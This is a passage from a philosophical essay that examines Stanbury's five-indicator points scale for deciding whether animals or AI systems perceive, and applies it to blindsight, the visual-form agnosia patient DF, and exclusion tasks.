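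The solution is to add a test of whether the animal knows what its action causes. Hurley describes rats that approach the place where food usually arrives. They do this less if the food has lost its value, but they keep doing it even if approaching causes the food to be withheld. Lever pressing shows nearly the opposite pattern. Rats soon press less when pressing no longer produces food, but if sugar has made them nauseous, they keep pressing for it until they encounter the sugar again. Hurley cites the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who hold that intentional action must be sensitive both to the outcome's value and to whether the action causes the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* likewise defines goal-directed behaviour by two tests. The second is contingency degradation, in which the animal starts to receive the reward whether or not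 it acts. If its behaviour is goal-directed, it should then act less.

Passing both tests shows only that an animal's action is goal-directed, whereas Stanbury's question is about the content that guides the action. A mouse could press a lever to get a drink while finding the lever entirely by touch. To test what the mouse sees, an experimenter could make a picture the only clue to which lever produces which flavour and then devalue one of the flavours.

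### The power of veto

The fourth indicator is whether the animal or AI system can hold back a response that the content invites. Holding it back is evidence of control, while being unable to do so is evidence of bypassing. This indicator follows from Stanbury's argument about the broken rudder and the chip in the brain.

Stanbury's main evidence of bypassing is an experiment from 2000 by Pisella and colleagues. People pointed at a target that sometimes jumped, with instructions to stop moving if it did. Their hands followed the target anyway, and they expressed frustration when they touched it. Stanbury takes this to show that the dorsal stream, a visual pathway that guides movement, can act independently of the person. He compares it to a Mars rover, an analogy from the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner. An operator on Earth chooses a rock, and the rover works out the exact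 route.

The philosophers Berger and Mylopoulos object that the experiment only shows that intentions cannot affect movements lasting less than about 300 milliseconds. Stanbury doesn't fully rebut this, but replies that acting independently of the person still seems to be a feature of the pathway. The participants knew they had touched the target when they weren't supposed to, so their failure to stop in time is poor evidence that they didn't perceive it. A fair test has to leave enough time for a veto. A response that continues for several seconds despite a good reason to stop would be better evidence that perception is absent.

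A second automatic response can look like a veto of the first. For example, a closing lift door reopens automatically when something interrupts a beam of light. Observation alone may not distinguish a veto from an automatic response. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* gives the example of a blink and a wink, which can look the same although a blink is usually automatic and a wink voluntary.

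An experimenter could instead give the individual an arbitrary rule, such as to continue when a blue light appears and stop when a yellow one does, and later reverse it. An individual with a general power of veto should be able to adapt, whereas a built-in override would keep following the old rule. The omission test is similar for animals, which must hold back a response to get the reward. Exclusion tasks are a comparable test for people who may not have consciously seen a stimulus. Even repeated success at stopping only shows that the individual had control on those occasions. The same content might still influence it in some other way that bypasses that control.

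### Self-prompting

People who need to make a call and see a phone normally pick it up without prompting. If someone has to point out the phone first, or persuade them to guess where it is, Stanbury thinks the content is not available to them in everyday life.

He describes self-prompting as including the ability to act "spontaneously and on cue". These are compatible because being prompted, in this sense, means needing instructions or encouragement from someone else. Person A responds to a cue, the green light, but nobody tells him that it has changed or that it is time to go.

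On that reading, the indicator is very easy to imitate. A robot vacuum cleaner on a timer starts by itself every morning, and a pupil narrows without instruction. Self-prompting is good evidence only if the timing of the action depends on the individual's goals. An experimenter could leave a phone on the table every day but give the person a reason to call someone only on certain days. A timer would trigger a call whether or not there was a reason, and a reflex would trigger one whenever the phone was in view. With animals, researchers could remove the signals that usually announce a trial and vary how much the animal needs the reward.

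### Why five passes may not be five pieces of evidence

Stanbury calls the indicators "interconnected" and says that integration helps Person A satisfy the others. This makes sense, since knowing what a red light means helps him stop, plan a route and resist the urge to run. Elsewhere in the thesis, Stanbury reverses the influence and says that stronger coordination brings greater integration, comparing intentional coordination to a coat hanger that keeps the parts of cognition together.

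The indicators should occur together if intentional coordination lies behind all of them, but a simpler mechanism can also produce several at once. If we applied the indicators loosely, the crickets' learned expectation of water would satisfy three of them. It combines an odour with a memory and with current thirst, which looks like integration. It makes the crickets respond differently to the same odour at different times, which looks like flexibility. The odour also stops attracting them when they no longer want water, which looks like goal-directed behaviour.

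How strongly five passes support intentional coordination depends on how independent the indicators are. Suppose, for illustration, that we initially think a system is as likely as not to have intentional coordination, and that systems with it are three times as likely to pass each indicator as systems without it. If the passes are otherwise independent, five of them multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and the probability rises from 50% to about 99.6%. If a system that passes one indicator always passes the rest, five passes are no stronger evidence than one, and the odds rise only to three to one, a probability of 75%. The actual degree of dependence is probably between these extremes, but nobody has measured it.

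Some of the overlap is in the definitions. Stanbury includes the ability to act spontaneously and on cue in flexible behaviour, then describes self-prompting in almost the same words. He draws his description of flexibility from model-based learning. Pennartz and colleagues treat model-based learning and goal-directed behaviour together as one of six indicators, and suggest that a common brain system supports both. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* reports that the same group of volunteers was sensitive to devaluation in one task and made model-based choices in another. That fits a shared system, but two separate systems could produce the same result.

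Stanbury's use of the indicators adds to the problem, because a single observation can lower his assessment twice. When he assesses patients with damaged vision, he counts their surprise at succeeding as evidence against both integration and goal-directed behaviour, and their need for encouragement as evidence against both integration and self-prompting.

Experimenters could reduce the dependence by choosing tests that different mechanisms would fail. For instance, passing a contingency test adds a lot of evidence beyond passing a devaluation test, because a Pavlovian expectation can explain sensitivity to a reward's value but not sensitivity to whether an action produces the reward.

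### How much integration to demand

Person A can apparently connect what he sees with anything else he knows. If every perceiver had to do the same, few animals would qualify. Hurley argues that this is too much to ask of an agent. She holds that animals can have their own reasons for acting even if those reasons only work in particular contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". She contrasts this with inferential promiscuity, the ability to reason with a piece of information in any context.

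Her main example is an experiment by the psychologist Sarah Boysen with a chimpanzee called Sheba. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish she chose, and Sheba got the sweets in the other dish. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, so she kept getting fewer. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately started choosing the smaller number and getting the larger reward, but when the sweets came back, she went back to pointing to the dish with more.

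Perhaps Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't stop herself from pointing to the larger pile. Hurley thinks a later experiment counts somewhat against this. When one dish held sweets and the other a numeral, the temptation to point to the sweets should have been especially strong, yet three of the five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. Hurley suggests that symbols let the chimpanzees use a reason they otherwise could not, but accepts that further work might favour a different explanation.

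Either way, Sheba could easily tell which pile was larger. She failed to use that information to get what she presumably wanted when the sweets were in front of her, but succeeded when numerals replaced them. If we required integration in every context, we might wrongly conclude that she didn't perceive the sweets.

Human reasoning can depend on context too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They should choose the D and the 7, but Hurley reports that 90 to 95% of people choose only the D, or the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so the task is to catch cheats. Hurley's explanation is that people have the general ability but don't always use it.

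Godfrey-Smith gives another reason for caution in *Representation and Integration in Animal Minds*. He suggests that our everyday picture of how mental states interact may come from public conversation, and that it might describe some human thought well but causes problems when we apply it more widely.

It therefore seems better to ask whether an animal can integrate content within some range of situations, including ones that matter to its species. Hurley describes early experiments in which chimpanzees competing for food took account of what a dominant rival had seen, but chimpanzees in a cooperative task failed to allow for a helper's false belief about where the food was. She only speculates that competition versus cooperation explains the difference. Still, a researcher who ran only the cooperative task would have missed the ability that chimpanzees showed when competing.

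Lowering the demand makes it easier for an isolated mechanism to pass, so there has to be a minimum. Hurley requires that an agent can pursue the same goal by different means and use the same means for different goals, and that it can make mistakes. The thermostat meets the first requirement in a simple way, but she thinks nothing in its workings settles whether it has made a mistake in pursuing one target or is just pursuing another. She thinks more complex control, together with an evolved function, is probably enough for an animal to make real mistakes, although she admits she has no conclusive argument.

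Hurley writes about acting for reasons, so using her minimum for Stanbury's test assumes that content belongs to an animal if the animal can act on it for its own reasons. That fits his emphasis on control. It would also mean that an animal could satisfy the integration indicator with content it can use for several purposes while foraging, even if it couldn't use that content in any other activity.

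## How many indicators must be met

Few animals or machines will satisfy all five indicators as fully as Person A does, so the test needs a rule for partial success. Stanbury proposes a points scale. Integration, flexible behaviour and goal-directed behaviour each earn 0, 2, 4 or 6 points, while the power of veto and self-prompting each earn 0, 2 or 4. The maximum is 26, and a system counts as perceiving if it scores at least 16. Slightly shortened, the levels are:

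| Indicator | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | None | Little indication | Good reason to think the content is integrated | Integrated, with no reasonable doubt |
| Flexible behaviour | None | Minimal indication | Mostly seems flexible | Maximally flexible |
| Goal-directed behaviour | None | Minimal indication | Mostly seems goal-directed | Fully goal-directed |
| Power of veto | Contradiction and bypassing | Mostly bypassed, with small signs of a veto | No contradiction or bypassing | Not available |
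| Self-prompting | None | Needs encouragement, but can then coordinate | Fully self-prompting | Not available |

Stanbury gives one example of a profile that only just passes, with 4 points for each of the first three indicators and 2 for each of the other two, for a total of 16. Such a system mostly seems flexible and goal-directed, but it needs encouragement to start and its control is "mostly bypassed". This is a surprising description of a perceiver, because Stanbury argues earlier that attribution lapses when something bypasses the individual's control.

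He introduces the scale by pointing out that members of a kind can differ in degree. A badly carved statue is still a statue, and a broken nail hurts, though less than a broken ankle. He then adds three more imaginary people to Person A, who would probably score the full 26:

- Person B satisfies some of the indicators completely, or most of them to varying degrees. Stanbury thinks most of us are like this in daily life.
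- Person C satisfies every indicator less fully than A or B. C's behaviour is fairly flexible, but some options seem to be beyond C, who also needs a prompt to get started. Intentional coordination might still appear, but only minimally.
- Person D responds only when asked. D may pursue a goal in particular tasks, but this looks more like habit than planning, and D has few ways of responding. Stanbury compares D with DF, a patient who lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning, and thinks D falls short.

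Stanbury doesn't score B, C or D, and his description of B doesn't guarantee a pass. Someone with full marks on integration, flexibility and goal-direction and nothing on the other two indicators would score 18, but someone with full marks on only integration, veto and self-prompting would score 14 and fail.

### Which combinations pass

Stanbury doesn't work out which combinations of scores pass, so the following counts are ours. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 possible combinations, and exactly a third of them reach the threshold of 16. All totals are even, so the nearest alternative thresholds are 14 and 18.

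| Threshold | Profiles that pass | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 288 | 50% |
| 16 | 192 | 33% |
| 18 | 111 | 19% |

These are shares of possible profiles, not of animals or machines, and real systems are unlikely to be spread evenly across them. Of the possible profiles, 177 (31%) score exactly 14 or 16. For any of these, judging a single indicator one level differently could change the verdict.

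A system can also pass without satisfying every indicator. It can score 20 with no integration at all, and 103 of the 192 passing profiles include at least one zero. But a system with the lowest non-zero score on every indicator gets only 10.

Stanbury could reply that no system scores 20 without integration, because it needs integration to be flexible and pursue goals. That is plausible. A mouse that stops pressing a lever for a drink it no longer wants must combine what it knows about the lever with what it now wants. But if the other indicators already require integration, scoring integration separately counts the same ability twice.

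A more serious problem is that a system can score zero for the power of veto, which means "contradiction and bypassing", and still reach 22. Stanbury could require at least 2 points for veto, which would reduce the number of passing profiles from 192 to 158. Requiring at least 2 points on every indicator would reduce it to 89. But either rule would make at least one indicator necessary, so a badly designed experiment could rule out a genuine perceiver. The people whose hands followed a jumping target despite their instructions might score zero for veto in that task, although they evidently knew where the target was.

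### What would justify the scoring

Stanbury doesn't explain why integration should be worth half as much again as self-prompting. The difference may just come from the layout of the scale, since he describes four levels for some indicators and three for others. It can nevertheless change the result. Suppose we expressed each score as a fraction of its maximum and gave the five fractions equal weight. Stanbury's example of a bare pass would then average 60%. If we made that the new pass mark, two other profiles would change places:

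| Profile (in the order of the scale) | Stanbury's total | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 16, pass | 60%, pass |
| 6, 6, 4, 0, 0 | 16, pass | 53%, fail |
| 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 | 14, fail | 60%, pass |

The levels don't all measure the same thing either. The higher levels for integration describe how confident we are that the content is integrated, whereas the top level for flexibility describes how flexible the behaviour is. An animal could therefore lose points for integration because researchers have hardly studied it, and the scale has no way to record when research is missing.

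Whether it makes sense to add the scores depends on what they measure. If they measure evidence, there is a standard justification for adding. Independent indicators multiply the odds of intentional coordination, each by its own likelihood ratio, *L*, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = log(initial odds) + log *L*₁ + log *L*₂ + … + log *L*₅

Points could replace these logarithms if every 2 points multiplied the odds by the same amount. If every 2 points tripled the odds and a total of 16 made them even, a total of 14 would mean a probability of 25%, and 18 would mean 75%. Full marks for integration would multiply the odds by 27 compared with a score of zero, and full marks for self-prompting would multiply them by 9. Nobody has estimated the real factors, and adding points would probably exaggerate the evidence because the indicators overlap.

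On this reading, the right threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. A researcher who wants to avoid missing an animal or AI system that perceives should require fewer indicators than one who wants to avoid mistaking reflexes for perception.

The scores might instead measure how much intentional coordination a system has. Stanbury's comparison with statues suggests this. But then we would need a reason to think that extra flexibility makes up for missing integration, and he doesn't give one.

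He chose 16 because he thinks it "mostly captures a distinction" between intentional coordination appearing and not appearing. He is open to revising it, and suggests that a lower threshold might reveal cases of unconscious perception. The choice could therefore affect the answer to the main question of his thesis, so it needs support that doesn't depend on the disputed cases.

Stanbury acknowledges that his scale looks like one for consciousness and mentions the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to assess patients with head injuries. That scale also adds scores with different maximums, but doctors can compare the totals with how patients later recover. We have no comparable outcome for checking whether a spider was perceiving.

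*Consciousness, concepts, and natural kinds* (2021) addresses a similar difficulty in measuring consciousness. Everyday measures, such as verbal report and intentional control of behaviour, are hard to apply to infants, people with brain damage, animals and AI systems, and may not be valid for them. The paper defends a "natural-kind strategy" for finding and validating other measures. This strategy treats consciousness as a real category in nature that researchers can investigate.

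Researchers could try something similar with Stanbury's scale by scoring many systems and looking for a gap in the scores. If most systems scored either below 8 or above 20, a threshold between those scores would mark a real division, but if the scores were spread evenly, any threshold would be a convention.

However, Stanbury presents the scale after suggesting that perception is a manifest kind, identified by how it appears to a well-informed observer. On that view, the obvious way to test the threshold of 16 is to check whether well-informed observers agree about which systems perceive, and whether 16 separates those systems from the rest better than other thresholds do, but he reports no such comparison.

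### Perception as a cluster

Stanbury says that things start "to get fuzzy" below a score of 16, but he doesn't give a score below which a system clearly isn't perceiving. He borrows the idea of a fuzzy middle from the philosopher Taylor, whose *Fuzziness in the mind* (2019) accounts for borderline cases without using points.

Taylor applies the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of kinds to perception. On this theory, many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, groups of properties that tend to occur together because shared mechanisms keep producing them. A member of the kind need not have every property. Evolution adds and removes properties gradually, so Taylor expects borderline cases where nothing determines whether something belongs to the kind.

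A property belongs in the cluster if it is scientifically useful, especially in explanations. Taylor starts with Burge's conditions and adds availability to attention, because psychologists use attention to explain how people select sensory information and how they see a colour or shape as belonging to a particular object. He expects there may be other properties to add.

Taylor holds that it can be indeterminate whether a state is perception for any of three reasons. Some of the properties may be missing, the underlying mechanisms may be only partly working, or it may be indeterminate whether one of the properties is present. The third can happen with attention, because attention consists of several abilities and a creature might have only some of them.

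The experiment with undetectable colour patches shows how this differs from a pass mark. Phillips denies that it shows the volunteers perceived the patches. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether they did, because there is evidence of constancy but not of the full range of uses characteristic of central agency. He concludes the same about the other leading examples of unconscious perception he discusses.

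Taylor doesn't think that having one of the properties is enough to make a case indeterminate, since some of them also belong to states that are clearly not perception. But he doesn't say how many are needed, and he thinks the boundaries of the indeterminate range may be indeterminate too. This avoids an arbitrary number but gives less guidance. His standard for clear cases may also be too high. If a state has to be available for all the uses people make of what they see, much ordinary animal perception might be indeterminate.

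### Indicators without a pass mark

Researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious also have to combine many imperfect indicators. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists 14, drawn mainly from scientific theories of consciousness. One indicator, from global workspace theory, is that a system broadcasts information to all its modules. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once.

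Butlin and colleagues study phenomenal consciousness, not perception, but their method offers an alternative to Stanbury's scoring. They hold that a system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but they set no pass mark. They also say that some indicators count for more than others and that some combinations make a stronger case. Having several specialised modules, for example, may be necessary for consciousness without making it much more likely. If an indicator is necessary, points for other indicators should not make up for its absence, as they can when points are simply added.

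Butlin and colleagues also identify which of their 14 indicators entail others. One is predictive coding, in which a system predicts its own input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Any system whose input modules work this way also satisfies two other indicators, so a simple tally would count one design feature three times. Butlin and colleagues left out a separate indicator for intentional agency because it was too similar to one already on the list. Stanbury does not adjust for overlap between his indicators.

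In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) use 206 indicators to calculate the probability that a system is conscious. They treat no indicator as necessary or sufficient. For most indicators, experts estimate how likely the system is to have the property. The model uses these estimates to update the probability that the system has broader features, such as self-modelling, which in turn updates the probability that it is conscious. It does this separately for 13 theories and other perspectives on consciousness, then averages the results, giving more weight to the perspectives experts consider more plausible.

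Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against consciousness in large language models from 2024, though not decisively, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. They urge caution about the exact probabilities. Their model needs a starting probability and assumes, among other things, that its indicators are independent, so it still has the problems of weighting and overlap. It improves on a points total by letting experts state how unsure they are that a system has some property, and by carrying that uncertainty through to the result.

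### Scoring with a range

A model like that needs far more information than anyone has about Stanbury's indicators. A simpler way to keep track of uncertainty is to give each system a range of scores:

1. For each indicator, choose the lowest and highest levels that someone could reasonably defend by citing the evidence and the wording of the scale. If nobody has tested the indicator, include every level.
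2. Add up the lowest scores, then the highest scores.
3. If the lower total is at least 16, the system passes. If the higher total is below 16, it fails. If the range straddles 16, the result is undecided.

Stanbury does not use this procedure, but his descriptions of Persons C and D are detailed enough to try it on.

| Indicator | Person C | Person D |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 2–4 | 0–4 |
| Flexible behaviour | 2–4 | 0–2 |
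| Goal-directed behaviour | 2–4 | 0–2 |
| Power of veto | 2–4 | 0–4 |
| Self-prompting | 2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 10–18 | 0–14 |

C satisfies every indicator to some extent, so it must score above zero on each. Stanbury doesn't mention D's power of veto, so D could score anywhere from 0 to 4 on that indicator. He doesn't directly discuss D's integration either, but elsewhere he counts a need for prompting as evidence against integration, so giving D full marks there would be hard to defend.

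The result for C is undecided, which fits Stanbury's remark that intentional coordination "might still appear". D fails by one step even on the most generous scoring, and would also be undecided if the threshold were 14.

The ends of a range are outer limits. The indicators' true scores are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, although a single observation can affect several of them.

An undecided result also differs from indeterminacy in Taylor's sense, which would remain even if we knew everything about the case. Learning more about what C can do could narrow C's range. But more evidence would not settle every disagreement about scores. Two people might accept the same experimental results and still disagree about whether an animal "mostly seems" flexible, and they would then need a clearer definition of that level.

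## What the test says about blindsight, damaged vision and hidden images

Stanbury uses three human cases to defend his criterion. The first is DF, the patient he compares with Person D. The second is blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. The third is continuous flash suppression, a laboratory technique that hides an image from people with healthy vision. Researchers often cite all three as examples of perception without consciousness. Stanbury assumes for the sake of argument that these people are unconscious of what they respond to, but argues that they don't perceive it either, because they cannot use it for intentional coordination.

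### Blindsight

Damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) leaves people blind in the corresponding part of their visual field. According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to show that such patients could still locate objects there if they agreed to guess. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues later named the effect blindsight.

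Their patient, known as DB, had lost his right V1 in an operation for a tumour and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* summarises the first experiments, from 1974. When a light flashed in the blind area, DB moved his eyes to where he guessed it had been, but they matched its position only weakly. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was much closer, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and did better with larger shapes. In the best-known task, the researchers showed him a striped circle. DB said he couldn't see the circle or its stripes, but when pressed to guess whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical, he was right 90 to 95% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

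More than thirty years later, DB could identify outline drawings of animals in his blind field up to 90% of the time. Phillips suggests that DB may have recovered some conscious vision by then. Metal clips in DB's brain prevent researchers from scanning it to check whether the surgeon removed all of V1.

Blindsight looks like a clear failure on Stanbury's indicators. Patients say they are guessing, often need persuading to guess at all, and are surprised to learn that they were right. One patient, GY, once suggested that the experimenters were showing him nothing and running a control condition. Stanbury takes this as a sign that the content never reached the rest of GY's cognition. He also says that blindsight is mostly restricted to forced choices, so a patient would not spontaneously pick up a coffee cup in the blind field and add sugar.

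This understates what patients can do. By Stanbury's own account, some can follow moving targets with their eyes, and some accurately reach for and grasp objects that they insist they are not aware of. They do these things at an experimenter's request, so their actions are not evidence of self-prompting, but a score of zero for flexible behaviour would be hard to justify.

Blindsight might fail an earlier one of Burge's conditions, objective representation. Stanbury grants that blindsight involves constancy, as Burge believes, but Phillips finds little evidence for this. Weiskrantz wrote in 2002 that he knew of no blindsight study of any visual constancy. Later research found that the patient DB matched colours by wavelength rather than surface colour, and that another patient, GY, detected motion only as a change in light over space and time, not as an object changing position. If these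 results are typical, blindsight lacks objective representation, so the question of whether the representation belongs to the individual doesn't arise.

### Blindsight as faint conscious vision

Stanbury treats guessing and surprise as evidence that patients cannot use the content. In 1983, John Campion and colleagues offered another explanation, that patients may have very faint conscious vision in the blind field and be too cautious to report it.

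Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate caution from the ability to detect something. They measure the ability, called sensitivity or *d*′, from how often a person says "yes" when a stimulus is present (the hit rate) and how often they say it when nothing is there (the false-alarm rate):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a bold observer says "yes" on 69% of trials with a stimulus and 31% of trials without one, while a cautious observer says "yes" on 16% and 2%, respectively. Both have a *d*′ of about 1. If they had to choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus, each would be right about 76% of the time, even though the cautious observer usually denies seeing anything.

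To be right 90% of the time in that kind of task, a person needs a *d*′ of about 1.8. If this person also denied seeing the stimulus on 95% of the trials when it was there, they would say "yes" on only about 3 in every 10,000 blank trials. DB's task was to tell two patterns apart, not to detect one, so the figures don't transfer directly to him, but they show that high accuracy combined with near-total denial requires extreme caution. Such caution may be plausible in someone who believes they are blind on one side. In his debate with Block, Phillips suggests that patients may have trouble adjusting a standard for "seeing" that suited their vision before the injury. Both accept that brain damage makes such cases hard to interpret.

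Some patients report more when researchers ask differently. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, studied a patient called GR, who showed the usual signs of blindsight when she could only answer "yes" or "no". When they offered her four options instead (a clear image, an almost clear image, a weak glimpse, or nothing seen), her answers fell between a weak glimpse and an almost clear image, and they concluded that her vision was severely degraded but conscious. *The nature of blindsight* notes that some patients do better when asked to report being "aware" of a signal than when asked to report "seeing" it. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient called SL, whose left V1 was completely destroyed, on orientation, colour, contrast and motion. Phillips lists both SL and GR as patients who reported awareness under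 different instructions.

A more generous scale can also make unconscious vision look conscious. The psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Anil Seth point out that someone might be aware of a flash without being aware that it was square. If that person correctly guesses "square" and reports a weak glimpse, the report doesn't show that they consciously saw the shape. GR's reports are therefore good evidence that she experienced something, but weaker evidence that she experienced the features she could discriminate.

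A stronger reply comes from *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015), which tested two macaques with damage to V1 on one side. The animals used eye movements to respond to identical stimuli in a forced-choice task and a yes-no task. In the affected visual field, their sensitivity (*d*′) was significantly higher in the forced-choice task, but there was no such difference for faint stimuli in the healthy field. Caution alone shouldn't produce this result, because *d*′ already allows for caution.

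Lower sensitivity in the yes-no task could still arise if the animals' standard for saying "yes" varied from trial to trial. If the standard varied as much as the sensory signal, measured sensitivity in that task would be only about 71% of its true value. Forced choices would avoid this problem because they only require comparing two signals. Phillips describes GY's results as fitting a standard that is cautious and, for stationary stimuli, unstable. Yoshida and Isa's result therefore counts against a consistently cautious standard, but not against a cautious one that varies between trials.

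*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* offers two more reasons to think that blindsight is not just a weaker form of normal vision. Surviving islands of V1 explain what some patients can do, but several others have blindsight with no working V1. And for certain stimuli, patients perform better on the blind side than on the healthy one. These findings are less of a problem for Phillips, who allows that the remaining experience may be highly abnormal as well as faint.

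The dispute affects Stanbury's test even though he sets consciousness aside. If patients are over-cautious, they will deny seeing anything, need encouragement to respond and be surprised when they succeed, whether or not they could use the content. Ordinary observers behave similarly at the limits of their vision. Phillips quotes a standard textbook by Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman, which says that people often say they are surprised to perform above chance when the differences between stimuli are small. Few would conclude that those people cannot use what they see.

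Researchers could assess blindsight more fairly by paying patients for correct responses, giving them plenty of practice and feedback, and then watching whether they start using the blind field for their own purposes. If patients who wanted coffee still didn't reach for a cup in the blind field, caution would be a less plausible explanation.

### Exclusion tasks and the power of veto

Exclusion tasks test whether people can avoid using a stimulus. Typically, an experimenter briefly flashes a word such as "leader" and then asks the volunteer to complete "lea" with any other word. Psychologists introduced the method to distinguish conscious from unconscious perception, reasoning that people can deliberately avoid a word only if they consciously saw it. Stanbury discusses these tasks only in connection with consciousness, but they are also a good test of his fourth indicator, the power of veto.

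To interpret the result, we need to know how often people choose the word without being shown it. Suppose 15% of people complete "lea" as "leader" when no word is flashed. If the figure falls to 5% after the flash, people are using the word to follow the instruction. If it stays at 15%, there is no sign that the flashed word had any effect. If it rises to 30%, the word is influencing people against their intentions, which is what Stanbury means by contradiction and bypassing.

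Troy Visser and Philip Merikle found in 1999 that volunteers could exclude words shown for 250 milliseconds but not words shown for 50. This may not be a limit on the power of veto, since another group, who started with $15 and lost $1 for each mistake, were much better at excluding the brief words. In a 2006 study by Gary Fisk and Steven Haase, volunteers again failed to exclude words shown for 50 milliseconds when they had to think of their own answer. They succeeded, without being paid, when they only had to choose which of two words had not appeared.

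These volunteers had more control than the original task showed. Block thinks they had consciously experienced the brief words all along, and that the incentive made the experience accessible. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine thinks the information was conscious but degraded, and that volunteers needed a good reason or an easier task to use it. On either view, one failure to exclude a word is weak evidence that someone has no power of veto. Repeated failures despite a strong incentive and an easy task would be much better evidence.

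There is some evidence of this kind for blindsight. According to *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey found that performance in an exclusion task got worse as the contrast of the stimulus increased, unlike in normal vision. The stronger stimulus seems to have made the unwanted response harder to avoid, whereas it should have made the instruction easier to follow if patients had faint but usable vision. This supports Stanbury's verdict on blindsight better than the guessing and surprise do, because caution does not explain why a clearer stimulus should lead to more errors. The evidence would be stronger still if the pattern held when patients had money at stake.

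### Scoring DF

After carbon monoxide poisoning, DF could still see colours but not edges or shapes, which is a different difficulty from having a blind area. She cannot recognise faces or tell a triangle from a square. Goodale and Milner showed her a slot that could be set at any angle. She did no better than chance at reporting the angle, but when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she turned the card correctly as she reached. She also shaped her grip to fit blocks whose size and orientation she couldn't describe.

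Goodale and Milner attribute this to damage in DF's ventral stream, the pathway that supplies the conscious vision we use to recognise things. Brain scans showed this damage, but they also showed that her dorsal stream still worked and could guide her movements.

Stanbury argues that DF fails every indicator. In the slot task, she says she is guessing, waits to be asked, and is surprised when the card goes in. He also relies on the philosopher Andy Clark, who says that DF wouldn't spontaneously try to post the card even if she knew there was a large prize for doing so. Clark would also bet that if she needed to block a gap between a sofa and a table, she wouldn't notice which piece of furniture would fit. Both predictions are plausible because the tasks require using shape for something other than guiding a movement already under way. But the furniture example is a thought experiment, and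 actually testing it would tell us more about DF's flexibility than repeating the card task.

DF's walks in the forest are harder for Stanbury to explain. Goodale and Milner report that she can hike along a rocky path and avoid the rocks, although she consciously sees only a blur of colours. The ground changes with every step, and nobody tells her where to put her feet. Stanbury replies that her dorsal stream would steer her round a sharp rock even if she wanted to step on it and injure herself, but he cites no case in which she tried to.

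We can use the low-and-high procedure to see how much difference the hike makes. We should score the shape and orientation of objects rather than their colour, because DF can evidently use the colours she sees.

| Indicator | Laboratory tasks only | With the hike |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| Flexible behaviour | 2 | 2–4 |
| Goal-directed behaviour | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Power of veto | 0–4 | 0–4 |
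| Self-prompting | 2 | 2–4 |
| Total | 4–14 | 4–18 |

- **Integration.** The angle of the slot combines with DF's intention to post the card, which is some evidence of integration. But she cannot connect the angle with words or report it in any other way, so 4 points would be too many.
- **Flexible behaviour.** Stanbury concedes that she may be more flexible than blindsight patients, and posting and grasping are different uses of shape. Zero is therefore too low. On the hike, someone could reasonably say that her behaviour "mostly seems" flexible.
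- **Goal-directed behaviour.** She posts the card because she wants to do what the experimenter asked, which could justify 4 points. But her surprise suggests that she did not expect the turn of her hand to succeed, and Stanbury would give her nothing.
- **Power of veto.** Stanbury infers a lack of veto from experiments on other people's dorsal streams. Since he cites no test of DF herself, every level remains possible.
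- **Self-prompting.** In the laboratory she needs encouragement but can then coordinate, which is the definition of 2 points. On the path she needs none.

On the laboratory evidence alone, DF falls short of the 16 needed to pass even with the most generous scoring, as Stanbury says. If the hike is also counted, the result is undecided. She would then pass only if nearly every scoring judgement favoured her, because a total of 16 allows only one indicator to fall below its maximum, and only by one level.

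The hike probably shouldn't count for that much. It is an uncontrolled observation of DF on a walk, and a blur of colours may be enough to show her roughly where the rocks are. Colours that she consciously sees could therefore explain some of the flexibility that we credit to unseen shape. Researchers could check by having her walk a path where the rocks and the ground are exactly the same colour.

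The most useful experiment would test DF's power of veto by asking her to hold the card so that it would *not* go through the slot. This would be an exclusion task done with the hand. If her hand kept turning to match the slot despite her efforts, she would score zero for veto, her highest possible total would drop to 14, and she would fail the test however we interpreted the hike. Success would be harder to interpret, because she might imagine posting the card, feel which way her wrist had started to turn, and then turn it the other way. She would be using the angle of the slot indirectly, through the feeling in her hand, and defenders and critics of the test would have to decide whether that counts as having the content available.

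Zięba's objection also applies here, since the angle of the slot explains how DF posts the card. DF scores low for this on Stanbury's scale, because higher scores go to those who can use the same content in many ways.

### Images hidden by flash suppression

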